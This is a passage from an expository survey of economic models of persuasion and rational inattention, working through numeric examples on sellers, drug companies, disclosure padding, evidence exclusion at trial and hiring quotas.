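
The term in brackets grows as the two posteriors move apart. The buyer reads every recommendation only if 2y − 1 is at least as large as this saving.

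The saving would be infinite if x were 0, so x must be positive. At λ = 0.455, the judge's attention cost, the policy that maximizes sales has x = 0.14 and y = 0.66, where the saving equals 2y − 1. The buyer then buys 31% of the time, compared with 25% under full disclosure.

One way for the seller to reach this outcome is to recommend every suitable product and 22% of the unsuitable ones. The buyer then overlooks about a third of her recommendations. She could instead leave out that third herself, and he would read everything she sends. Either way, she misleads him less than if his attention were free, in which case she would recommend 43% of the unsuitable products. That share falls steadily as the attention cost λ rises, to 33% at λ = 0.1 and 27% at λ = 0.25.

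A chapter of *Essays in Dynamic Games and Information Economics* on this model gives the general results. The seller distorts the information less than she would if learning were free, and the buyer takes in less information than he would under full disclosure. The seller is always worse off when the buyer is less attentive, but the buyer can take in either more or less information as his attention cost increases.

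The buyer gains from being somewhat inattentive. When attention is free, the seller leaves him with a net payoff of 0. At λ = 0.2 his net payoff is about 0.05, because she has to give him recommendations that are worth following. At higher costs his effort offsets more of the benefit, and above a λ of about 1.18 he ignores everything she offers. *Bayesian Persuasion With Costly Information Acquisition* (Matysková and Montes, 2021) explains that the buyer does badly in Wei's model when his cost is low because he will process almost anything, useful or not, so the seller gives him very little that is useful.

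This seller would like to make her material easier to absorb. Cutting the buyer's λ from 0.25 to 0.1 would raise her sales from 41% to 50% but lower his net payoff from 0.051 to 0.043, even though each unit of information would take him less effort.

### When the agent can investigate for himself

In Wei's model, the buyer can learn less than the seller offers but never more. Real buyers can also search online, and a politician who has heard from a tobacco company can commission research of his own. *Bayesian Persuasion with Costly Information Acquisition* (Matysková 2018), and later work by Matysková and Montes, model an agent who absorbs the principal's message without effort and then decides whether to learn more at a cost. He therefore learns at least what she tells him. If she only wanted him to decide well, she would tell him everything, since listening to her takes no effort.

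The seller has a harder problem. Suppose she again leaves the buyer at 0.5 after a recommendation, and investigating costs him λ = 0.455 per unit of information. He is too unsure to buy, so he investigates until his posterior is 0.1 or 0.9, which he reaches with equal probability. He therefore buys after half of the recommendations, or 30% of the time overall.

She could have investigated for him by sending messages that leave him at 0, 0.1 and 0.9 with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. He would then end up with the same beliefs and buy just as often, without any effort. She can improve on this policy by mixing the suitable products at 0.1 with a few unsuitable ones to create more recommendations that leave him at 0.9. Her best policy has posteriors 0 and 0.9, and he buys a third of the time.

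Matysková proves that the principal never needs to let the agent investigate. The principal supplies information for free and can lead the agent directly to the beliefs at which he would have stopped investigating. He won't investigate further at those beliefs, because otherwise he would not have stopped there. This holds even though he didn't reach them by investigating, because with the costs Matysková considers, two short investigations cost the same as one long one that leads to the same beliefs.

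The principal therefore faces an ordinary persuasion problem, restricted to posteriors at which the agent would act at once. For the buyer, these are the posteriors up to 0.1 and from 0.9 upwards. Matysková and Montes show that she can restrict her search further, to the end points of these ranges, or to their corners when there are more than two states. That leaves only four policies to compare here:

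| Posteriors | Sales |
|---|---|
| 0 and 0.9 | 33% |
| 0 and 1 | 30% |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 25% |
| 0.1 and 1 | 22% |

With a mutual-information cost, the list of candidates is finite for any number of states and actions. The method also works when the agent cannot investigate at all, as in the original prosecutor problem.

The buyer never investigates, but he benefits from being able to. If he couldn't, the seller would leave him with a payoff of 0. Because he can, he gets recommendations that are right 90% of the time, and his payoff is 0.267.

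The next table compares the two models for the same buyer. In the ceiling model, λ is the cost of taking in the seller's information, while in the floor model it is the cost of learning anything beyond that information.

| λ | Sales, ceiling | Buyer's net payoff, ceiling | Sales, floor | Buyer's net payoff, floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 0 | 30% | 0.300 |
| 0.1 | 50% | 0.043 | 30% | 0.300 |
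| 0.25 | 41% | 0.051 | 31% | 0.295 |
| 0.455 | 31% | 0.038 | 33% | 0.267 |
| 0.8 | 15% | 0.010 | 39% | 0.214 |
| Too high for him to learn anything | 0% | 0 | 60% | 0 |

A higher cost of learning hurts the seller in the ceiling model and helps her in the floor model. Both models often apply to a real seller, because her customers have to read her material and can also look elsewhere. Such a seller wants her brochure to be easy to read and independent reviews to be hard to find.

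Matysková and Montes prove that lowering the agent's cost of investigation never helps the principal, whatever the number of states and actions, because it shrinks the set of beliefs at which the agent acts without investigating further. With two states and two actions, the lower cost never hurts the agent, as long as the principal can gain from persuading him, but with more actions it can hurt him.

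### Why cheaper learning can hurt the agent

In Matysková and Montes's own example, an adviser and an investor would agree on the direction of a trade, but not on its size, if they knew which way the market would move. Both think it is equally likely to rise or fall. The investor can buy or sell one or two units, or do nothing. If he knew the direction, he would want to trade two units, while the adviser would want him to trade only one. Each loses the squared difference between the investor's trade and the trade he or she would want if the direction were known.

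If the adviser tells the investor everything, he trades two units in the right direction. He loses nothing, and she loses 1. She prefers to leave him unsure enough to trade only one. If he cannot investigate, he trades one unit as long as his confidence in the direction is no higher than 0.875, so she raises it to exactly that level. Her loss is then 0.5, all of it from the one trade in eight that goes the wrong way, and his is 2.

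Now suppose the investor can investigate. At a confidence of 0.875 he is indifferent between one unit and two, so a little more information could change his trade, and he would look for it. The adviser therefore has to tell him less, to keep his confidence further from 0.875. The payoffs here are larger than the buyer's, so the relevant values of λ are larger too.

| Investor's λ | Confidence after the advice | Investor's loss | Adviser's loss |
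|---|---|---|---|
| He cannot investigate | 0.875 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 15 | 0.844 | 2.25 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.827 | 2.38 | 0.69 |
| 6 | 0.792 | 2.67 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |

Between the first row and the fourth, both of them become worse off as λ falls. The investor would do better if he could promise never to investigate, but the adviser has no reason to believe him, because at 0.875 he would want to investigate. When λ falls just below 6, he no longer settles for one unit at any level of confidence. The adviser can no longer prevent the trades she dislikes, so she tells him everything to ensure they at least go in the right direction. The investor is therefore worst off when λ is just above the level at which she gives up trying to prevent those trades.

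If the investor instead wants to trade one unit and the adviser wants him to trade two, more information cannot make him trade too much by her standards, so she discloses everything at any λ.

In another of Matysková's examples, the agent has a default action, which the principal likes least, a safe action, which she likes better, and a risky action, which can earn her the most. He needs stronger evidence to take the risky action than the safe one. When he cannot investigate, she gives him evidence that sometimes makes the risky action attractive. When he can, he needs even stronger evidence to take the risky action, and she finds it more profitable to steer him to the safe one. Being able to investigate lowers his payoff from 0.857 to 0.828.

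All of this assumes that the agent can investigate in any way he likes. Suppose instead that the buyer can only take a test with a fixed fee and a fixed accuracy. The seller may then do best to give him just enough encouragement to pay for the test, and rely on the test to convince him. Because she leaves him indifferent about taking it, the fee equals his expected gain from it. Matysková finds that the buyer is best off when the fee is intermediate, because the seller then prefers to convince him herself and he gets useful information without paying.

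The argument can also fail if knowing a little makes it easier to learn more, for example because the buyer then knows where to look. If the seller does part of the buyer's investigation for him, he may investigate further than he would have alone, so she may prefer to give him no information.

### When the principal does not know who will pay attention

Wei's seller knows the buyer's attention cost and how much he values the product, but someone who advertises to the public knows neither. Dall'Ara (2025), in *Persuading an Inattentive and Privately Informed Receiver*, models an audience whose members differ in both respects. To make this possible, the paper simplifies attention so that the agent chooses his effort, which is the probability that he sees the principal's message. He understands all of the message if he sees it and acts on his prior if he doesn't.

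A film distributor who wants people to go to the cinema fits this model. Suppose a film's quality is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A viewer who sees the film gets a payoff equal to its quality, and one who stays at home gets his outside option c. The distributor chooses what the trailer reveals about quality, and the viewer decides whether to make the effort to watch the trailer.

Watching takes the same effort whatever the trailer reveals. In Lipnowski and colleagues' model and in Bloedel and Segal's, an uninformative message takes no effort to process. Dall'Ara's model suits cases where the burden of attention is the time it takes. His example is a person who spends effort looking for news in a feed that contains only friends' updates and advertisements.

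A trailer fills seats only if people watch it and then decide to see the film. Dall'Ara calls the first step the extensive margin of persuasion and the second the intensive margin. Ordinary persuasion models have only the intensive margin.

The extensive margin, the viewer's choice of whether to watch the trailer at all, limits what the distributor can do. Suppose first that she knows every viewer has an outside option of 0.7. If watching took no effort, she would use the same glowing trailer for every film of quality above 0.4. These films are worth 0.7 on average, so viewers would just be willing to go, and she would fill the cinema for 60% of films. But a viewer gains nothing from this trailer, so he won't watch it if watching takes any effort.

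The trailer's value to the viewer is the share of films that get the glowing version, times the amount by which their average quality exceeds 0.7. The more it costs him to watch the trailer, the more informative the distributor has to make it. If watching costs him 0.02, she has to raise the cut-off for the glowing version from 0.4 to 0.476, and he goes to 52% of films. If it costs 0.04, she has to raise the cut-off to 0.6, and he goes to 40%. A trailer that revealed exactly which films were better than his evening at home would be worth 0.045 to him, so he never watches the trailer if it costs more than that.

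Now suppose that each viewer knows his own outside option and the distributor knows only how these options vary across the population. Dall'Ara proves that if the options cluster around a single most common value, one of the distributor's best policies is to reveal the exact quality of every film below some threshold and give the same trailer to all the films above it.

Suppose that the most common outside option is 0.5, and that options become steadily rarer towards 0 and 1. A film that people believe has quality 0.2 then attracts 8% of them, and one of quality 0.4 attracts 32%, an average of 20%. If the distributor makes the two films look the same, people expect 0.3 from both, and each attracts only 18%. With good films, the distributor does better by making them look the same. Films of quality 0.7 and 0.9 attract 82% and 98%, an average of 90%, but each attracts 92% if people cannot tell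 them apart. Most people already want to see a good film, so the distributor gains fewer viewers by revealing that one film is excellent than she loses by revealing that another is merely good.

The table shows her best threshold in this population when everyone has the same cost of watching. Without a trailer, half of the population would go.

| Cost of watching | Threshold below which she reveals quality | Share of people who go |
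|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.227 | 55.0% |
| 0.02 | 0.256 | 52.9% |
| 0.04 | 0.288 | 51.6% |

Dall'Ara proves for a general population that the principal reveals more when attention has a small cost than when it has no cost. Wei's seller does the same. Dall'Ara suggests that attention constraints can lead interested parties to supply more information.

When watching the trailer costs 0.02, people with outside options between 0.20 and 0.60 watch it. People with worse options go to the cinema anyway, and people with better ones stay at home. The distributor cares most about the viewers near 0.60, who go only if a trailer persuades them. If she kept the threshold at 0.227, people with options above 0.587 would not watch the trailer. Raising the threshold makes a glowing trailer stronger evidence that the film is good, so some of them watch it again. This doesn't affect viewers near 0.20, who watch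 only to avoid very bad films, because the trailer already reveals those.

Dall'Ara shows that she gains nothing by making different trailers for different people and letting them choose according to their tastes. Each viewer would pick the trailer most useful to him, and she can design a single trailer that is exactly as useful to every viewer as the one he would have picked, and that leads him to the same choices. This holds for any distribution of tastes and attention costs.

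### When attention itself is the aim

Some principals profit directly from attention. Dall'Ara considers a dictator who owns a country's media and wants citizens both to support him and to watch, because he collects the advertising revenue. If all citizens have the same attention cost and most are initially sceptical of him, his best policy can be to report bad news accurately, send one favourable message in moderately good states, and send another in the best states. The second favourable message lets him influence how many people watch separately from what viewers do afterwards.

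A principal who earns by the minute, such as a platform that sells advertising, can also choose when to release information. Suppose she wants to keep the buyer from the earlier example on her site and doesn't care whether he buys. Knowing whether the product suits him is worth 0.3 to him. If each minute costs him 0.01, he will spend at most 30 minutes on average to find out. She could promise the answer after exactly 30 minutes, but once he had waited 29, he would be willing to wait another 30, and she would be tempted to postpone it. She avoids this problem by revealing the full answer at a random moment, with a chance of one in thirty in each minute, and nothing before then. However long he has already waited, he expects to wait another 30 minutes, so he is always just willing to stay and she gains nothing by delaying. He eventually learns the answer and makes the right choice, but on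 average his time costs him as much as the answer is worth.

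## When several parties supply the information

So far one party has controlled the information. When sellers compete, a buyer who gets too little from one could turn to another. Jain and Whitmeyer (2021), in *Competitive Disclosure of Information to a Rationally Inattentive Consumer*, show that competition can take away a seller's power to steer the buyer's attention, partly because the buyer is inattentive. But in Persson's model of sellers who compete for attention, more suppliers can leave the buyer knowing less.

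### Two drug companies and one doctor

Jain and Whitmeyer's main example is a doctor who chooses between two companies' drugs for the same condition. Each drug is good with probability μ, independently of the other. The doctor's material payoff is 1 if he prescribes a good drug and 0 otherwise, and a company gets 1 if he prescribes its drug. Each company chooses an information policy about its own drug, for example by deciding how much of its trial evidence to publish.

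The doctor starts with one company's evidence and can choose any garbling of it. He can then read about the other drug or prescribe immediately, and he may prescribe a drug he has read nothing about. For each drug, his attention cost is k times the average squared distance between his posterior probability that the drug is good and the prior μ.

Suppose μ = 0.5, k = 1 and both companies publish everything. The doctor reads about one drug until his posterior that it is good is 0.25 or 0.75. At 0.75 he prescribes it, and at 0.25 he prescribes the other drug without reading about it. He prescribes a good drug 62.5% of the time.

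Now suppose that company A publishes less, and that the doctor looks at A's evidence first. The table shows his best response.

| What A publishes | Posterior on A | Posterior on B | Good drug prescribed | Attention cost | A's share of prescriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.25 or 0.75 | 0.5 (unread) | 62.5% | 0.0625 | 50% |
| Only enough to reach 0.4 or 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.15 or 0.65 | 62.5% | 0.0625 | 50% |
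| | 0.6 | 0.35 or 0.85 | | | |
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.25 or 0.75 | 62.5% | 0.0625 | 50% |

If company A withholds information, the doctor makes up for it with evidence about B. Neither A nor B gains by withholding, so full disclosure by both companies is an equilibrium.

### Why one source can replace the other exactly

Let a and b be the doctor's final beliefs about the two drugs, and let g be the gap between them. He prescribes the drug with the higher belief, so his material payoff is on average μ plus half the gap. What he learns about one drug does not predict what he will learn about the other, so his total attention cost is k times the average of g². His net payoff is therefore

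μ + average of (g/2 − kg²).

The expression in brackets is largest when g = 1/(4k), which is 0.25 in the example. The doctor does equally well with any way of reading that always ends with this gap, whichever drug he reads about.

If the gap between a and b is always 1/(4k), each company gets half of the prescriptions however the doctor divides his reading. The difference a − b averages zero because both drugs start at the same prior, so it must be positive half the time and negative half the time.

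This requires that the doctor can create the whole gap by reading about one drug. His posteriors are then μ − 1/(4k) and μ + 1/(4k), and both must lie between 0 and 1. Jain and Whitmeyer prove that full disclosure by both companies is an equilibrium if and only if k is above 1/2 and μ lies between 1/(4k) and 1 − 1/(4k). At k = 1 this covers priors from 0.25 to 0.75, and at k = 5 priors from 0.05 to 0.95. The doctor reads something however high k is, so the result does not come from his giving up on reading.

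Outside that range the doctor needs both sources, and a company can exploit this. Suppose k = 1 and μ = 0.2. Given all the evidence, the doctor reads about the first drug until his posterior is 0 or 0.24. At 0 he prescribes the other drug. At 0.24 he reads about the other drug until his posterior on it is 0 or 0.49, and he prescribes it 41% of the time. If its maker publishes only enough to raise his posterior to 0.41, he stops there and prescribes it 49% of the time. The company loses nothing if the doctor reads its evidence first, because he then stops at 0.24 anyway, so at least one company will withhold evidence.

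If company A were the only supplier, it would also withhold information, as Wei's seller does. In the example with μ = 0.5, if the doctor prescribed A's drug whenever he was indifferent, A would publish nothing and the doctor would always prescribe its drug.

### Inattention can improve the prescription

Competition alone would not make the companies publish everything. Suppose attention is free, both companies publish everything, and the doctor reads about A first. If A's drug is bad, he prescribes B's without checking it, since it cannot be worse. A can do better by leaving a little doubt when its drug is bad. The doctor then checks B's drug, and if that is bad too, he prescribes A's. With μ = 0.5, A's share rises from 50% to almost 75%. A doctor with even a small attention cost, however, would not check B's drug when he is nearly certain that A's is bad.

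If the companies announce their policies in advance and attention is free, there is only one equilibrium. With μ = 0.5, each company's evidence makes the doctor's posterior equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and he reads all of it. The table compares this with full disclosure at several attention costs.

| k | What the companies publish | Good drug prescribed | Doctor's net payoff |
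|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Part of the evidence | 66.7% | 0.667 |
| 0.6 | Everything | 70.8% | 0.604 |
| 0.75 | Everything | 66.7% | 0.583 |
| 1 | Everything | 62.5% | 0.563 |
| 2 | Everything | 56.3% | 0.531 |

When k is between 0.5 and 0.75, patients do better with a doctor who finds reading tiresome than with one who reads without effort. The doctor does worse at every positive k in the table than at k = 0. As k rises further, the companies still publish everything, but he uses less of it.

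Jain and Whitmeyer also find that full disclosure remains an equilibrium under the same conditions if the doctor can see both policies before he reads anything, because he can go straight to the company that has not withheld. Full disclosure can also be an equilibrium when the drugs have different priors. At k = 1, it is enough that both priors lie between 0.25 and 0.75 and differ by at most 0.25. If A's drug has a prior of 0.6 and B's has a prior of 0.5, A gets 70% of the prescriptions and cannot change this by withholding.

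In another variant, a company that publishes more makes its evidence easier to use, so the doctor needs less effort to reach any given posterior. A company can't discourage him by being obscure, because that only makes its own evidence harder to use, and he can still read the rival's with the same effort. The conditions are the same as before, with k now standing for his attention cost when a company publishes everything.

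Full disclosure is not the only equilibrium. If the doctor can't see what a company has published until he looks, and he expects both to publish nothing, he looks at neither. A company that did publish something would then go unnoticed. Jain and Whitmeyer focus on the equilibrium that is best for the doctor, which they consider the natural choice in many situations. But nothing in the model guarantees that the companies will reach it.

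In *Competing to Commit*, Cusumano, Fabbri and Pieroth (2023) let two firms that sell the same good compete for a consumer who must make an effort to process their offers. Because he might not notice that an offer is bad, he is reluctant to buy. Competition lowers prices, as usual, but it also leads him to buy more often than he would if the firms colluded. When his attention cost is high enough, the extra sales outweigh the lower prices, and the firms earn more by competing.

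### Too many offers

Persson (2018) models attention differently in *Attention manipulation and information overload*. The agent can examine only a few things closely (two in the main version), and he must first sort through what people send him.

Suppose an investor can study two funds in depth. Studying a good fund is worth 10 to him on average and studying a poor one is worth 2. A fund manager must pay to send him a message. Opening a message costs the investor 1 and tells him whether the fund is good or poor. There are ten good funds and an unlimited number of poor ones.

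When sending a message is expensive, only managers of good funds do it, because an investor who studies a fund is more likely to invest if it is good. Receiving a message then proves that the fund is good, so the investor doesn't need to open it. As sending becomes cheaper, managers of poor funds send messages too.

| Messages from good funds | Messages from poor funds | What the investor does | His payoff |
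|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Studies the one fund | 10 |
| 10 | 0 | Studies any two | 20 |
| 10 | 10 | Opens about 4 messages to find two good funds | 16.2 |
| 10 | 40 | Opens about 9 messages | 10.7 |
| 10 | 90 | Opens none and picks two at random | 5.6 |
| 10 | 990 | Opens none and picks two at random | 4.2 |

Persson uses "information overload" to mean that beyond some point, the more messages the investor gets, the fewer he processes and the worse he does. Simon's remark that information uses up attention does not imply this, because a person with limited attention could still pick the best two items from a growing number if picking took no attention. In Persson's model, more messages also make it harder to pick.

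Each manager ignores the effect of his message in making the other messages harder to find. If one manager ran all the funds, he would send two messages, both about good funds. Overload also weakens the incentive to improve funds. If managers could pay for improvements, they would stop doing so once the investor picked at random.

Persson's evidence includes 1970s experiments in which shoppers became worse at picking the best product when given a great deal of information about many brands. Another case is a Swedish pension reform that asked savers to choose up to five of 456 funds. A third made no choice and went into the default fund. Overload is a plausible reason, though people also accept defaults because they trust them or never get round to choosing.

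### Burying what the law requires

If a customer would decline an offer without examining it, his attention can only help the seller. But if he is already inclined to accept, attention can only lose the sale, so the seller would rather he directed it elsewhere.

Suppose a bank offers a credit card to a customer of the second kind. The card is worth 10 to him if its fees are low, which has probability 0.8, and −20 if they are high. On average it is worth 4, so without further information he takes it. The bank would prefer not to mention the fees, but the law makes it include a clause about them. If the fees are high and the customer reads the clause with full attention, he discovers this 90% of the time and declines.

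Now suppose the bank adds clauses that don't affect the card's value. The customer can study two clauses, and checking whether a clause matters costs him 0.2. Persson's (2017) working paper, *Attention Manipulation and Information Overload*, proves that if checking one clause is worthwhile, so is continuing until he finds the one that matters, because each irrelevant clause he eliminates raises the odds that the next one matters. With k clauses, this takes (k + 1)/2 checks on average.

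In this example, the customer searches if there are up to 33 clauses. At 34 the search is no longer worth the effort, so he studies two at random and gives each half of his attention. If half his attention reveals high fees 70% of the time, he discovers them only 4% of the time. A handful of extra clauses would not have helped the bank, because the customer would have searched through them. The bank therefore either states the fees on their own or hides them among enough clauses that he won't search.

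As the cost of adding clauses falls to zero, so does the customer's chance of learning what the bank must disclose. He then knows no more than he would without the mandate, although the bank has fully complied. Persson cites an analysis of checking accounts at the ten largest US banks, in which the median disclosure statement was 111 pages long and no bank put its key fee information on one page. The model would predict this, but it could also happen because legal departments want to cover every contingency.

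### Rules about how to disclose

If a bank can defeat a disclosure mandate by adding more information, one remedy is to regulate the form of disclosure as well as its content. Persson (2013) concludes that laws may have to do this to have any effect. A rule that made the bank print its fees in a box on the first page would keep the other 33 clauses from obscuring them.

The bank can respond by replacing the card's single fee with a thousand small charges, credits and discounts that add up to the same amount. From any one of them, the customer can infer almost nothing about the rest. Each is relevant, and the bank can describe each in plain language. But the customer can study only two, and what he learns barely changes his estimate of the card's value, so he takes the card regardless. Persson calls this complexification, and shows that it can wipe out the whole benefit of the disclosure rule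 when splitting up the payoff costs almost nothing. A landlord does the same by splitting the rent into separate charges for maintenance, parking, laundry and moving in.

Regulators would then have to intervene in the design of the product, which Persson considers much harder than regulating disclosure. In food, for example, a US-style ingredient list leaves out "incidental additives", so producers can replace an ingredient that customers avoid with several such additives that do the same job.

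These tactics appear only when the customer would buy without looking. A seller whose customers would otherwise decline wants to explain, so it keeps the product simple and sends no irrelevant material. Such a seller needs no disclosure rule, and a seller whose customers would buy without looking can easily evade one. Persson's 2013 version also describes distraction, in which the seller talks up a second topic that the customer cares about. A ban on padding would not stop this, because the second topic is useful to the customer, as the alibis were to the judge.

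### Why the two models disagree

The largest difference is how much effort it takes to ignore irrelevant information. The doctor, like the judge, can skip irrelevant pages without effort, so a company could not hide anything by padding its trial report. The bank's customer has to open a clause to find out that it is irrelevant. If he could skip irrelevant clauses as easily as the doctor skips pages, for instance with a reliable search for the word "fee", padding would not hide anything from him either.

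Conversely, if the doctor had to sort the evidence page by page, a company with awkward side effects to report might be glad to publish everything, because he could miss them. In their own example, Jain and Whitmeyer cite an estimate that a doctor would need 600 hours to skim one month's research relevant to general practice, and they describe companies designing pamphlets so that the favourable findings stand out. Their full-disclosure equilibrium is good for the doctor only if he can pick out the relevant evidence from what the companies disclose.

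The models also differ in what a supplier gains from attention. Company A gets half of the prescriptions whether the doctor reads about its drug, B's, or both, so it has no reason to attract or avoid his attention. A fund manager earns nothing unless the investor studies his fund, while the bank loses customers when they study its fees. In *Competing for Attention in Financial Markets*, firms compete for attention itself, and more competition makes them less likely to disclose.

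Finally, the doctor has to choose one of two drugs, so only the comparison matters, and evidence about either drug helps him make it. The bank's customer is deciding whether to take a card at all. He learns nothing about this bank's fees by reading about a rival's, so a rival's openness does not make up for what he has missed. Jain and Whitmeyer note that their result still holds if the doctor can also prescribe neither drug, as long as that option is not too attractive. Competition therefore gives less protection to a customer who would be nearly as happy with no card than to a patient who needs one of the two drugs.

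## Rules of evidence, quotas and rewarded summaries

A principal who wants to steer attention often cannot design the message herself. A trial judge has to admit or exclude each item of evidence as the two sides present it. A regulator may not control what a firm's managers read, but she can set rules about whom they hire. These instruments are cruder than a freely chosen information policy, but they address the same problem of an agent who stops learning sooner than the principal would like.

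### Excluding evidence

Under Rule 403 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a judge may keep relevant evidence from the jury if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof. Jeremy Bentham argued in 1827 that excluding evidence made verdicts worse. The usual defence of exclusion is that jurors give some kinds of evidence too much weight. Lester, Persico and Visschers (2012), in *Information Acquisition and the Exclusion of Evidence in Trials*, offer a defence that holds even if jurors reason perfectly.

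The principal is now a judge, and the agent is a juror. The judge decides which items of evidence the juror may see, and the juror decides which of those to examine. The juror must either examine an item in full, which takes a fixed amount of effort, or ignore it.

In their example, a juror must decide whether a car was going faster than 50 miles per hour. He initially thinks all speeds between 0 and 100 are equally likely, and a wrong verdict costs him 100. Suppose an eyewitness can say whether the car was going slower than 20, and following her testimony costs him 5. An engineer's report shows whether the speed was between 10 and 50, and working through it costs him 35.

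| What the juror examines | Wrong verdicts | Effort | Juror's net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 0 | −50 |
| Eyewitness | 30% | 5 | −35 |
| Engineer's report | 10% | 35 | −45 |
| Both | 0% | 40 | −40 |

If the eyewitness says the car was going at least 20, its speed was between 20 and 100, and the juror finds that it was speeding. He is wrong whenever the speed was between 20 and 50, which is 30% of the time. With the report alone, he is wrong only when the speed was below 10.

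Given both items, the juror listens to the eyewitness and ignores the report. If the judge excludes the eyewitness, the juror reads the report, and wrong verdicts fall from 30% to 10%. His payoff falls by 10, while the expected loss from wrong verdicts falls by 20. Lester and colleagues assume that society can neglect the juror's effort because a verdict matters much more to the people it affects than to him.

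The eyewitness displaces the report because the two overlap. The report prevents 40 wrong verdicts in 100 on its own, but only 30 after the eyewitness has testified, which isn't worth an effort of 35. The alibi displaced the forensic evidence in the same way, but there the judge could read any part of the file. This juror has to take each item whole, so exclusion can help even when there are only two states, as it did when the judge had just two ways to learn about the defendant.

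Improving the evidence can make verdicts worse. Suppose the eyewitness can say only whether the car was going slower than 10. Her testimony then doesn't overlap with the report, which still prevents 40 wrong verdicts in 100, so the juror examines both and is always right. If her memory improves so that she can also recognise speeds between 10 and 20, he stops after her testimony and is wrong 30% of the time. The judge can cut this to 10% by excluding her testimony, but not to zero. The example also works as a comparison of two jurors, one of whom gets more out of the same testimony. A judge may therefore have to exclude more evidence when the jury is more capable, which is the opposite of what the usual defence implies.

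Excluding evidence cannot help when the items are complements, meaning that each is worth more to the juror once he has examined the others, as long as examining one item does not make the next more tiring. Any item he would examine from a reduced set is then at least as worthwhile to examine when he has the full set, so he still examines it. Lester and colleagues use this to explain why the unfair-prejudice rule is characteristic of common-law countries. In continental systems, one official typically gathers the evidence, which is more likely to form a single coherent story. In an adversarial trial, each side tells its own story, and the items in one often overlap with items in the other. For example, the prosecution may use a parking ticket to place the defendant in a neighbourhood where the defence says he was visiting a relative. The explanation is plausible, but the two kinds of system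 differ in many other ways, including how much they use juries.

Whether to exclude an item depends on everything else in the case, so Lester and colleagues argue for leaving the decision to the judge instead of writing general rules. But the judge needs to know a lot. In the car example, excluding the eyewitness helps only if the report takes an effort between 30 and 40. Below 30, the juror would have examined both items anyway. Above 40, he reads nothing once the eyewitness is gone, and is wrong 50% of the time instead of 30%. The model also assumes that the judge wants only accurate verdicts. A judge who favoured one side could use this discretion to steer the jury toward evidence that suits her.

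### Quotas on what the agent chooses

A quota restricts the agent's choices without changing the information available to him. Norway, for example, required listed companies in 2006 to raise the share of women on their boards to 40%. In *Attentional Role of Quota Implementation* (2019 working paper, published in the *Journal of Economic Theory* in 2021), Matveenko and Mikhalishchev study how a quota affects the attention of the person who has to meet it. In their model, a manager incurs a mutual-information cost when he learns about candidates. The principal sets the share of hires that must come from each group, and the manager chooses how much to learn about each candidate.

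Suppose that for each vacancy the manager chooses between an insider, who is certain to be worth 0.5 to the firm, and an outsider, who is worth 1 if good and 0 if bad. One outsider in ten is good. With λ = 0.228, the manager behaves like the judge in the earlier examples. Left to himself, he would stop learning when the probability that the outsider is good reached 0.1 or 0.9. That probability is already 0.1 at the start, so he hires insiders and never looks at an outsider's application.

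| Required share of outsiders | Outsiders hired who are good | Good outsiders who get the job | Average value of a hire | Information the manager processes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No quota (he hires none) | – | 0% | 0.500 | 0 |
| 9% | 75% | 67.5% | 0.523 | 0.134 |
| 18% | 50% | 90% | 0.500 | 0.146 |
| 50% | 20% | 98.5% | 0.348 | 0.067 |

A manager who has to hire some outsiders has a reason to find out which of them are good. Matveenko and Mikhalishchev prove that under a quota he learns something unless the difference in value between two groups of candidates is the same in every state. In this example, a 9% quota maximises the average value of a hire. It raises that value by 0.0225 and lowers the manager's payoff, net of attention costs, by 0.008, so the principal could compensate him out of the gain.

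When the quota is 18%, a candidate's chance of getting the job depends only on the two candidates' values, not their groups. Matveenko and Mikhalishchev call this a fair quota, and it has the same effect as hiding the candidates' groups from the manager. The firm's hires are somewhat worse than under the 9% quota, because the manager also hires more bad outsiders by mistake. At 50%, he has to hire so many outsiders that careful selection is hardly worth the effort.

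A quota can also reduce learning when the manager would have learned a lot without it. If half of the outsiders were good, he would hire outsiders half of the time and process 0.368 units of information. A quota that held outsiders to a quarter of hires would cut this to 0.184 units and lower the average value of a hire from 0.70 to 0.62.

The manager's best response has nearly the same form as the boss's response to the assistant's memos:

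probability of hiring candidate i = q_i e^((v_i − φ_i)/λ) / Σ_j q_j e^((v_j − φ_j)/λ).

Here q_i is the required share of hires from i's group, v_i is the candidate's value, and φ_i is an adjustment that makes the actual shares equal the required ones. The manager acts as if each hire from that group reduced his payoff by φ_i. A principal who paid him the corresponding subsidies would get the same hires. In the example, a subsidy of 0.193 for each outsider hired replaces the 9% quota. It would cost her 0.017 per vacancy, which is most of her gain of 0.0225.

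Studies of Norway's board quota disagree about its effect on firms. Matveenko and Mikhalishchev cite one that found a fall in firm value, one with more data that found no significant effect, and one that found that the women who joined boards after the quota were better qualified than those who joined before it. They suggest that their model could explain these differences, since a quota can raise or lower quality. This supports the model only weakly, because the model would fit almost any combination of findings.

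The principal has to know the candidate pool to choose a good quota. If she sets a 9% quota because she believes 10% of outsiders are good, but the true share is 3%, only 28% of the outsiders hired are good and the average value of a hire falls to 0.481. Matveenko and Mikhalishchev give two examples of a principal who doesn't know either the insider's value or the share of good outsiders, and considers a range of values equally likely. In both examples, no quota raises the average value she expects.

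The result that a quota always leads to learning also has an exception. *Essays on the implications of bounded rationality to choice* (Mikhalishchev, 2022) points out that if attention has a fixed cost, the manager may prefer to fill the quota blindly. This could easily happen in practice, since even a brief interview takes time to arrange. The thesis also shows that when a manager is wrong about a group's abilities, some quota makes him choose as if his beliefs were right. To find that quota, the principal has to know both the group's true abilities and the manager's mistaken beliefs.

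### Choosing who will do the learning

A principal may be able to avoid quotas and subsidies by appointing a different expert. Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues (2022), in *Optimally Biased Expertise*, study a principal who chooses among experts with different initial beliefs. The experts all want the right decision as much as she does and have the same attention cost. The one she appoints decides what to learn and then acts, and she controls neither choice.

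Suppose a president must choose between policies L and R, and believes that R is right with probability 0.7. She and every expert value a right decision at 1 and a wrong one at 0. The table shows how often she expects each expert to be right. At the higher attention cost, an expert who shares her belief learns nothing, but would learn something if the cost were slightly lower.

| Expert's initial probability that R is right | Right decisions, λ = 0.455 | Right decisions, λ = 1.18 |
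|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (the president's own belief) | 90.0% | 70.0% |
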